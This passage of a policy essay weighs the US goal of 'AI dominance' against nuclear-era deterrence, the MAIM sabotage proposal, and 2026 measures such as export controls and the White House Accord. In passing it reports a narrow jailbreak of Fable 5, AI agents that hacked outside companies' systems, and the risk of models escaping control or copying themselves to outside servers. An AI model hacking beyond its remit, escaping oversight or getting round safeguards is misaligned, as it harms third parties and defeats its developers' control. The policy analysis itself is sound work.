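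Damage limiting has no such stopping point. If the United States had become good enough at shooting down missiles, the Soviet Union would have lost its second strike. At a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defenses were destabilizing for this reason. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021). The archive also notes that both countries kept seeking an advantage and neither wanted to be "inferior", so mutual deterrence did not end their competition.

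### Superiority and "sufficiency"

Other American officials thought a large lead kept the peace. In February 1966 Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, argued that the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons had been stable because the Soviets were "on the political offensive and we are not". *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes US superiority as the most stabilizing influence Nitze could imagine. His argument would also support AI dominance, since by his reasoning a lead is harmless if the country holding it does not want to attack.

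When President Richard Nixon took office in 1969, he learned that the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. He had promised to restore "clear-cut American military superiority", but a week after his inauguration he told reporters that "sufficiency" was a better term. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* notes that he never raised the goal of superiority again.

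At first "sufficiency" was as vague as "dominance" is now. Nixon's deputy defense secretary, David Packard, reportedly called it a good word for speeches that meant nothing beyond that. But five months after Nixon introduced the word, he approved a definition. *National Security Decision Memorandum 16* (1969) told agencies to plan for:

- a second strike reliable enough to deter a surprise attack
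- forces that would discourage the Soviet Union from striking first in a crisis
- the ability to stop the Soviet Union from doing significantly more damage to the United States than it would suffer itself
- defenses that could keep the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch low

The copy of the memorandum in the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) is marked top secret. Officials may likewise have a definition of AI dominance that they haven't published, but companies, allies and most agencies can't follow it without seeing it.

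Nixon also had political reasons to choose the word "sufficiency." Arms Control Wonk (2013) explains that Moscow would never have accepted American superiority in arms talks, and skeptics of the talks in Washington would have rebelled if he had openly abandoned it. "Sufficiency" let him negotiate without conceding that the United States had accepted parity.

He also gave the word a meaning that has no equivalent in the main documents on AI dominance. In *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, he wrote that the Soviet Union must not be able to "reasonably interpret" American forces as a threat to disarm it. Success therefore depended partly on how the Soviet Union perceived American forces.

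Nixon's officials could compare US and Soviet nuclear forces by counting missiles. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had 1,440 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, while the United States led in submarine-launched missiles by 656 to 350, according to TIME's *Nixon's World*. Nixon concluded that small advantages had little military relevance and that seeking large ones would start a "pointless" arms race.

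Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, called nuclear superiority meaningless in 1974. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and found the prospect of Soviet superiority alarming, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). Even though they could count the missiles, people who had spent years managing nuclear weapons still disagreed about what a lead was worth.

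### Air supremacy, full-spectrum dominance and primacy

US air warfare doctrine distinguishes degrees of control that AI policy conflates. A force has *air superiority* when it can operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference" from enemy aircraft and missiles. It has *air supremacy* when the enemy can't interfere effectively anywhere in the area of operations.

Air superiority can therefore be local and temporary. A force might hold it over one city for an afternoon and still lose some planes. Under air supremacy, the enemy's air force and missiles no longer affect the outcome.

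In 2000 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, set a similar goal for every kind of operation. Their *Joint Vision 2020* called for "full spectrum dominance", the ability to "defeat any adversary and control any situation". Three years later, American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks but spent years failing to control the country. The Pentagon later adopted other planning concepts, and its 2018 National Defense Strategy said that "every domain is contested", including air, sea and space.

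*Primacy* is a broader political goal: preventing any other country from becoming an equal. Its best-known official statement is a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, which Pentagon officials wrote in early 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. The draft's first objective was "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival". The draft also proposed respecting other advanced countries' interests enough to discourage them from "challenging our leadership", which meant even allies were potential challengers. The New York Times published parts of the draft in March, and officials removed the most controversial language after protests at home and abroad.

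The political scientists Barry Posen and Andrew Ross compared primacy with three other strategies in a 1997 article, *Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy*. They wrote that supporters of primacy believe only a preponderance of American power ensures peace, and that a balance between great powers isn't enough. Posen and Ross doubted that this preponderance could last, because other countries' economies grow and their governments tend to join forces against the strongest country.

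Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance most resembles primacy, because the 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance also treated the rise of a serious challenger as a failure.

### Where AI dominance doesn't fit

Deterrence and superiority both concern what one country can do to another by force. If AI dominance means market share, it depends on customers' consent, unlike air supremacy. Customers such as hospitals aren't opponents, and they can stop using American models if they choose.

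Competition law offers a better comparison for the commercial side of the goal. European courts call a company dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers, and they usually presume this when its market share is 50% or more. But this test applies to one company at a time. If several American companies split 80% of a market and compete hard, customers can still bargain with them, and the US government can't set their prices. The government can cut off foreign customers, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but that power is more like a blockade than a monopoly.

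There is also no agreed unit for counting AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of AI systems' abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Researchers can estimate a country's computing power, but that measures what goes into AI systems rather than what they can do in a war.

Disagreement over who is ahead in AI makes a stable balance harder to reach. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could check. Two governments that can't agree on who is ahead would struggle to write a similar agreement for AI. Rendall and colleagues also warn of a more dangerous result, in which both countries go to war because each believes it has a good chance of winning.

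### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the *security dilemma* in 1950. A country that arms itself to feel safer makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack.

McNamara described the same process in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967), calling it the "action-reaction phenomenon". His example was a heavy missile defense covering the whole United States. The Soviets would respond by building enough missiles to "cancel out our defensive advantage", according to the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). Although he recognized this problem, McNamara used the same speech to announce a smaller system, aimed mainly at China.

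Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In his time, missiles on submarines eased both problems. They were hard to destroy and therefore good for retaliation, but they weren't accurate enough to wipe out the enemy's missiles in a surprise attack. So a country could add more of them without causing much alarm.

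AI largely fails Jervis's second condition, because a data center looks the same from outside whether it is training a model to discover medicines, repair security flaws or break into a power grid. Experts disagree about the first condition. Rendall and colleagues cite concerns that AI could help an attacker find submarines or build a nearly perfect missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. Even if he is right, a government that fears a disarming attack might be quick to attack in a crisis.

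Mutual deterrence eases the security dilemma because both countries can be secure at once. Dominance in the military sense rules this out. If the United States achieved it, China's safety would depend entirely on American goodwill. Chinese leaders would therefore have to treat the attempt as a threat even if they believed current US leaders were peaceful, because a later president might not be.

Nitze would have answered that American intentions were what mattered, and that the years of nuclear monopoly proved it. The monopoly may have been stable while it lasted, but the Soviet Union didn't accept it and built its own bomb within four years. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than at any other time. It cites President Kennedy's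 estimate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a "1 in 3 to even" chance of ending in war.

The dilemma is weaker if dominance means selling more chips and software, because China would lose money and influence but not its ability to defend itself. But one American official can truthfully tell Beijing that the goal is market share while another tells the armed forces to seek dominance in war.

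### The War Department's AI strategy

Hegseth did that in his January 2026 AI strategy, one of three memoranda he issued together on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

He used the phrase "Military AI Dominance" several times without defining it, and his remarks suggest different degrees of control. He wanted the military to "build on its lead", which is superiority. He also wanted it to maintain "overmatch", a military term for an advantage so large that the enemy can't cope with it. New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance* reports that he said in a speech in Texas a few days later that dominance was necessary "so no adversary can exploit this technology". Taken literally, that would be close to supremacy and out of reach, because other countries' forces can already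 download capable open-weight models.

The strategy's seven lead projects show more clearly what he wanted in practice. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to destroying it). That goal will be hard to reconcile with the agreement on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks. Another project, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons "in hours not years".

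Only one project, Project Grant, is about deterrence. It is meant to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth didn't explain further, but this sounds like applying pressure to an adversary and using AI to study the reaction. Assured destruction was deliberately static, because a rival who knows what will happen after an attack has no reason to test it. Constantly changing pressure might make an opponent more cautious or might look like preparation for an attack.

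In the strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, so he could have been telling the department to field systems that might not behave as intended. But he didn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" in the ordinary sense of fitting with a policy. He may only have meant that commanders shouldn't wait until every office agrees.

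The rest of the memo suggests a high tolerance for risk on either reading. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also gave them 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, so that suppliers' usage policies wouldn't limit what the military does with a model.

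In 2023, officials balanced speed and safety differently. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* also aimed at speed, but its stated goal was "decision superiority", meaning better and faster decisions than the enemy's. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to a report from Joint Base San Antonio. In her view, safety is part of military strength, so an unreliable system gives its owner no advantage.

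Hegseth had reason to hurry, because a force that takes three years to approve a tool may fight with one that is badly out of date. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has also argued that the department historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). But the danger of delay depends on how close the enemy is, and the danger of a faulty system depends on its job. An error in a program that schedules repairs is a nuisance, while an error in choosing targets could kill allied troops or start a war. Hegseth treated both kinds of system the same way. Because he expected the race to continue for the foreseeable future, his reasoning also sets no date at which the department could safely be more cautious.

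The armed services have adopted the language. On April 20, 2026, the Department of the Air Force released data and AI strategies, which it presented as a way to maintain "air and space dominance", according to the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. The department's *DAF AI Strategy* uses that phrase a page away from the goal of "reestablishing deterrence". Planners evidently see no conflict between the two. The goals would conflict if dominance meant that China could no longer retaliate, but not if it just means having very good aircraft.

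### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

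The argument starts with *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A country that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. It might also lose control of what it had built. A rival would have reason to fear both outcomes, so it would try to stop the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on model training at first and missile strikes on data centers as a last resort. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much reason to attempt intelligence recursion.

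*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotaging such a project would be self-defense.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens sabotage before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

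Supporters want governments to make this arrangement safer. Rivals would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and agree on escalating responses, starting with mild ones. They would leave data centers without heavy defenses and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Later, they would let each other verify what the data centers were doing.

Whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) applies to US policy depends on what "dominance" means. No government would bomb a data center to stop American companies from reaching 80% of a market. But the United States would use many of the same data centers to seek both market share and superintelligence, so a rival would have to work out which goal the country was pursuing.

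### Could a rival see it coming?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments trying to deter superintelligence would watch chips and data centers and miss breakthroughs in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

Arnold describes two mistakes American spies could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, which could lead to an unnecessary attack. Or they might overlook a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent placed to monitor a project can steal its secrets and speed up their own side's work.

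Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. They also point out that leading AI projects need data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Researchers have already estimated the size of a Huawei data center partly from satellite images, but such images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model.

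For deterrence, the time a government has to act matters as much as what it can see of a rival's AI project. David Abecassis, who set out conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks recursive self-improvement could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections. If Abecassis is right, a government would have to attack before it could confirm its suspicions.

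### Where is the red line?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that a country could use "salami slicing" to move toward superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI on its own would be a clear red line. They also say that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how devastating the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

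The second answer is better than the first. AI already does part of the work of building AI, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a recursion have arguably begun. "Fully autonomous" research would be the end of a gradual change, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when the work no longer needed people. The power grid comparison shows that vague threats can work, but everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, while a rival might never learn that a laboratory had made its research fully autonomous.

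### Would sabotage start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the US government might act as if their threat of sabotage were empty.

Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if they could see an intelligence explosion under way.

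Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence. They argue that without agreed steps for escalation, a frightened government might go straight to a major attack, while steps that begin with minor sabotage give both sides time to negotiate. This helps only if the target reads the first step as a warning, and a government that has told its forces to treat AI as a race might read it as the start of a war.

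Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja discuss. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. Deterrence normally works by threatening a punishment that outweighs what an act could gain, but here the punishment leaves the country roughly where obeying would.

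Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers and might choose less dangerous research methods. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to delay a rival, but it implies that MAIM might not prevent a bid for dominance.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later put numbers on the dispute. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a series of plausible steps can still be fairly unlikely as a whole.

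Other RAND work proposes ways to achieve security without either dominance or threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. It compares these steps to the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough, as a missile submarine could survive a first strike, would have less reason to attack early or to insist on being first. China could adopt the same strategy without making the United States less safe.

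## What does the policy say about risk, and what does it leave out?

The AI Action Plan contains detailed advice on stopping people from misusing, stealing or attacking American AI, but it never mentions the danger that an AI system could escape its developer's control. In June 2026 the government added secret hacking tests and put export controls on two Anthropic models, but these steps also mainly addressed hackers and foreign users. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers AI systems that misbehave on their own, but it is voluntary.

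### What the Action Plan covers

In the plan's introduction, which CNAS reproduces, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promised to keep "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

The phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The administration dislikes the term and renamed the government's AI Safety Institute to CAISI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The plan still covers some AI safety work under the heading of national security. The table lists the plan's main recommendations on risk, based on the copy AGORA published.

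| Risk | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse to build weapons or hack | CAISI, with other expert agencies | Test frontier models for dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
| Deepfakes in court | NIST and the Justice Department | Consider a formal guideline for detecting fakes; advise agencies on a standard for evidence |
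| Theft of AI technology | The Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders |
| Engineered diseases | The White House science office for data sharing; nobody named for the main rule | Make federally funded institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Homeland Security | Set up a center for sharing information on AI security threats; advise companies on weaknesses specific to AI |
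| Poor testing | NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Publish guidelines for agencies' own tests; develop better ways to measure AI; build places to try out new systems |
| Models that nobody understands | The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Fund research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack |
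| AI failures | NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Add AI to the standards and playbooks of emergency response teams |
| "Emerging and unforeseen risks" | Nobody named | No separate action; CAISI's tests come closest |

*Interpretability* research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. *Control* research usually means finding ways to prevent harm from a system that may be working against its developers.

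The rule on DNA suppliers is the strictest item, because the plan calls for enforcing it instead of trusting institutions to say they comply. AI developers face nothing similar. CAISI is supposed to test their models "in partnership" with them, so a company could refuse. Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the help against theft but thought mandatory security requirements might eventually be necessary. She also supported the work on emergency response, comparing AI with nuclear energy, where a few major accidents undid decades of progress.

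The plan also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

### What the Action Plan leaves out

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of frontier AI into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole (summarized in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The Action Plan covers misuse thoroughly but has much less on the other two.

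Loss of control is a malfunction in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't readily stop it. The plan comes close to discussing this in its section on interpretability, which acknowledges that experts often can't explain a model's output. But the problem it identifies there is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". Its section on emergencies is about systems that "fail". The plan mentions "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in AI from adversaries. When it refers to a model's "alignment", it means whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

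The plan doesn't name loss of control over AI as a danger, and this omission affects who prepares for an emergency. The plan gives several agencies a role if a spy steals a model, but it assigns nobody to deal with a model that copies itself to an outside server. For research, the omission might not matter if the government funds the right work, since better control methods would help whatever officials call the danger.

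The plan also sets no condition for slowing down. CAISI would test models for dangerous abilities, but no test result would delay a release or have any other consequence. The plan treats slowness only as a problem, saying that large organizations, and health care in particular, are adopting AI too slowly.

The plan says little about who will bear the harms and expenses of AI. The introduction promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but the plan later recommends studying job losses and paying to retrain workers displaced by AI, so it evidently assumes some replacement will happen. It promises an affordable power grid without explaining who will pay for the extra capacity that data centers need. It mentions legal liability only once, when it recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations in case they relied on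 theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The policy also lacks a plan for what happens after the US wins the race. The introduction predicts a "golden age", with new medicines, materials and forms of art, but it doesn't explain how the country would share the gains or whether officials would restore any of the rules they removed to help win it.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio could answer that they wrote the plan for "near-term execution" and left distant problems for later. That is a fair defense of the plan's silence about winning, but a weaker one of its silence about control, because AI companies were reporting out-of-control agents about a year later.

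### Dominance as a test for state laws

Trump used the goal of dominance to oppose state AI regulation in his order of December 11, 2025. The order makes it US policy to sustain and enhance American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws that conflict with this policy. Since nobody has defined dominance, the secretary had wide discretion over which laws to list.

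A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department withholds some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would override state ones.
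- The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The order also asks for a draft federal law to replace state rules. Trump released a legislative framework in March 2026.

The administration's main objection to state AI laws is their cost. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the aim as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". In the order, the administration argues that 50 sets of rules are hardest on startups and that some states regulate companies beyond their borders. It also objects to laws that it believes force bias into AI, citing a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.

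Congress had already rejected a more direct version of this idea in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Opponents argued that the ban would endanger children online, according to K-12 Dive. The December order partly addresses this concern by exempting child safety from the federal law it proposes, but the exemption doesn't apply to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

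The Action Plan had already recommended limiting AI-related funds for states with burdensome rules. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as a way to achieve an effect similar to that of the failed ban, and thought its impact would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related".

State laws cover some of what the Action Plan leaves out. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. If the federal government got rid of such laws, no federal rules would replace them. Around the time of the June 2026 order, Representative Lori Trahan noted that no federal law governed how companies build, test or release the most powerful AI systems. thezvi quotes her and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, in *Trump Signs Executive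 Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Ball agreed that Congress should act, and argued that a federal law should override state ones because frontier models are plainly interstate commerce.

Ball makes a good case for one national law, but the same argument is much weaker as a reason to remove state laws first, because Congress might take years to replace them.

### Secret tests and early access

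In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. This led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump first dropped because he thought it might be too burdensome, then signed on June 2, according to thezvi.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has two parts that affect AI developers. The first is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models".

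The second part is a voluntary framework. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A hospital network or a power company might then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its computers before criminals could use it to attack them.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws, and it tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

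Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Sources told Axios that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it.

Open-weight models are exempt, which fits the Action Plan's aim of having leading American open models. The exemption is odd as a safety policy, though, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

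### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It used an unpublished letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the general public. Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way around those safeguards, that got Fable 5 to provide information about security weaknesses in websites. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the jailbreak as narrow, meaning it didn't unlock everything the model could do. The article cites Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and thought such information was far more useful to defenders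 than to attackers.

A second letter on June 26 let certain trusted partners use the models again. Fable 5 returned to the public in July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

OpenAI was more cautious after this. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a wider launch in early July.

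### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to "de facto licensing". Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, and companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Writers on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary approval system in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune (2026) that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

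The export controls are legally compatible with the order's promise not to create licensing, though Conner considers them a stark contradiction of it. The promise covers only the order's section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's control of exports. According to Just Security, a legal publication, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Commerce already had a statute it could use to restrict foreign access, and that was enough to cut off Americans' access to a model too.

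The critics disagree about what should happen next. Thierer objects to the burden itself. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies appeal to the courts. He warns that without such limits, a president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election.

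De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise in which officials would publish the AI abilities that lead to a review but keep the tests secret. They used to do this for encryption, publishing the strength that required an export license while keeping their methods of assessing it classified. But the framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered.

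The government now has a way to slow a release, which the Action Plan didn't provide. But companies can't tell in advance what would make officials use it.

### The White House Accord

The document that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

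1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

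The first layer also commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This goes beyond the Action Plan and Order 14409 because it covers a model that breaks into a computer without being asked.

The signers had reason to include it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents involving their AI agents. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* cites Reuters on cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other companies.

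Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signers only promise to meet regularly to develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended the signing but did not sign.

All four layers also depend on the company's willingness to act on what it learns. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have listened to those warnings, but none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public what its auditors find.

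The signers disagreed with Trump's advisers about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

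### Do the 2026 measures cover out-of-control AI?

Most of the new measures assume that the danger comes from a person, such as a criminal, a spy or a foreign soldier with access to a powerful model.

| Measure | Main threat | Does it cover AI acting against its developer's wishes? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests and early access under Order 14409 | Attackers with a powerful model | Partly | No |
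| Criminal enforcement under Order 14409 | People who use AI to break into computers | Rarely | Yes |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign users getting around safeguards | No | Yes |
| White House Accord | Models that don't behave as intended | Yes | No |

The cyber tests are somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that is good at hacking could do more damage if it escaped. But the order describes tests of what a model can do, and a model's ability to break into a bank doesn't show whether it would try without instructions.

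The timing of the tests is also a problem. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally in March and plans to give it to outside partners in June. The government's 30 days of access would begin in May at the earliest. If the model attacked another company's computers during a test in April, officials would have had no chance to examine it. In August the administration reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which lengthens the period before officials can examine them. The America First Policy Institute, although it supports Trump, also considers undisclosed models a loophole in the June policies, since the best models are those that companies have just finished training and haven't announced.

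Criminal law doesn't fill the gap either. The main federal computer crime law generally requires prosecutors to prove that someone broke in knowingly or intentionally, so a company whose agent hacked a stranger against the company's wishes might not be guilty of a crime, even if it was careless.

LawAI, a group that researches AI law, calls for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, the power to investigate them and more information on how companies use AI internally. The Super Intelligence Force has a committee considering one part of this, how companies should warn the government of breaches, but the force's report isn't due until February 2027.

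The government has acted most forcefully on a narrow jailbreak and left the companies to deal with agents that had already hacked outside systems. One explanation is that export controls were legally available, while no statute covers runaway agents. The goal of dominance probably contributed too, because keeping a model from foreigners can protect an American lead, while telling an American company to stop using its own agents would reduce that lead.

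### Safety research as part of dominance

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that safety supports dominance, which they define as developing and deploying the most capable models faster and more widely than adversaries do. They argue that hospitals, banks and armed forces will hesitate to use AI they can't trust, and that companies can't responsibly release a model that helps people make viruses without good safeguards. A country that learns to predict and control its models can therefore put better ones to use.

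They also point to public opposition, which has slowed or stopped data centers and other projects. In their view, an accident could shrink the United States' lead more than careful testing would.

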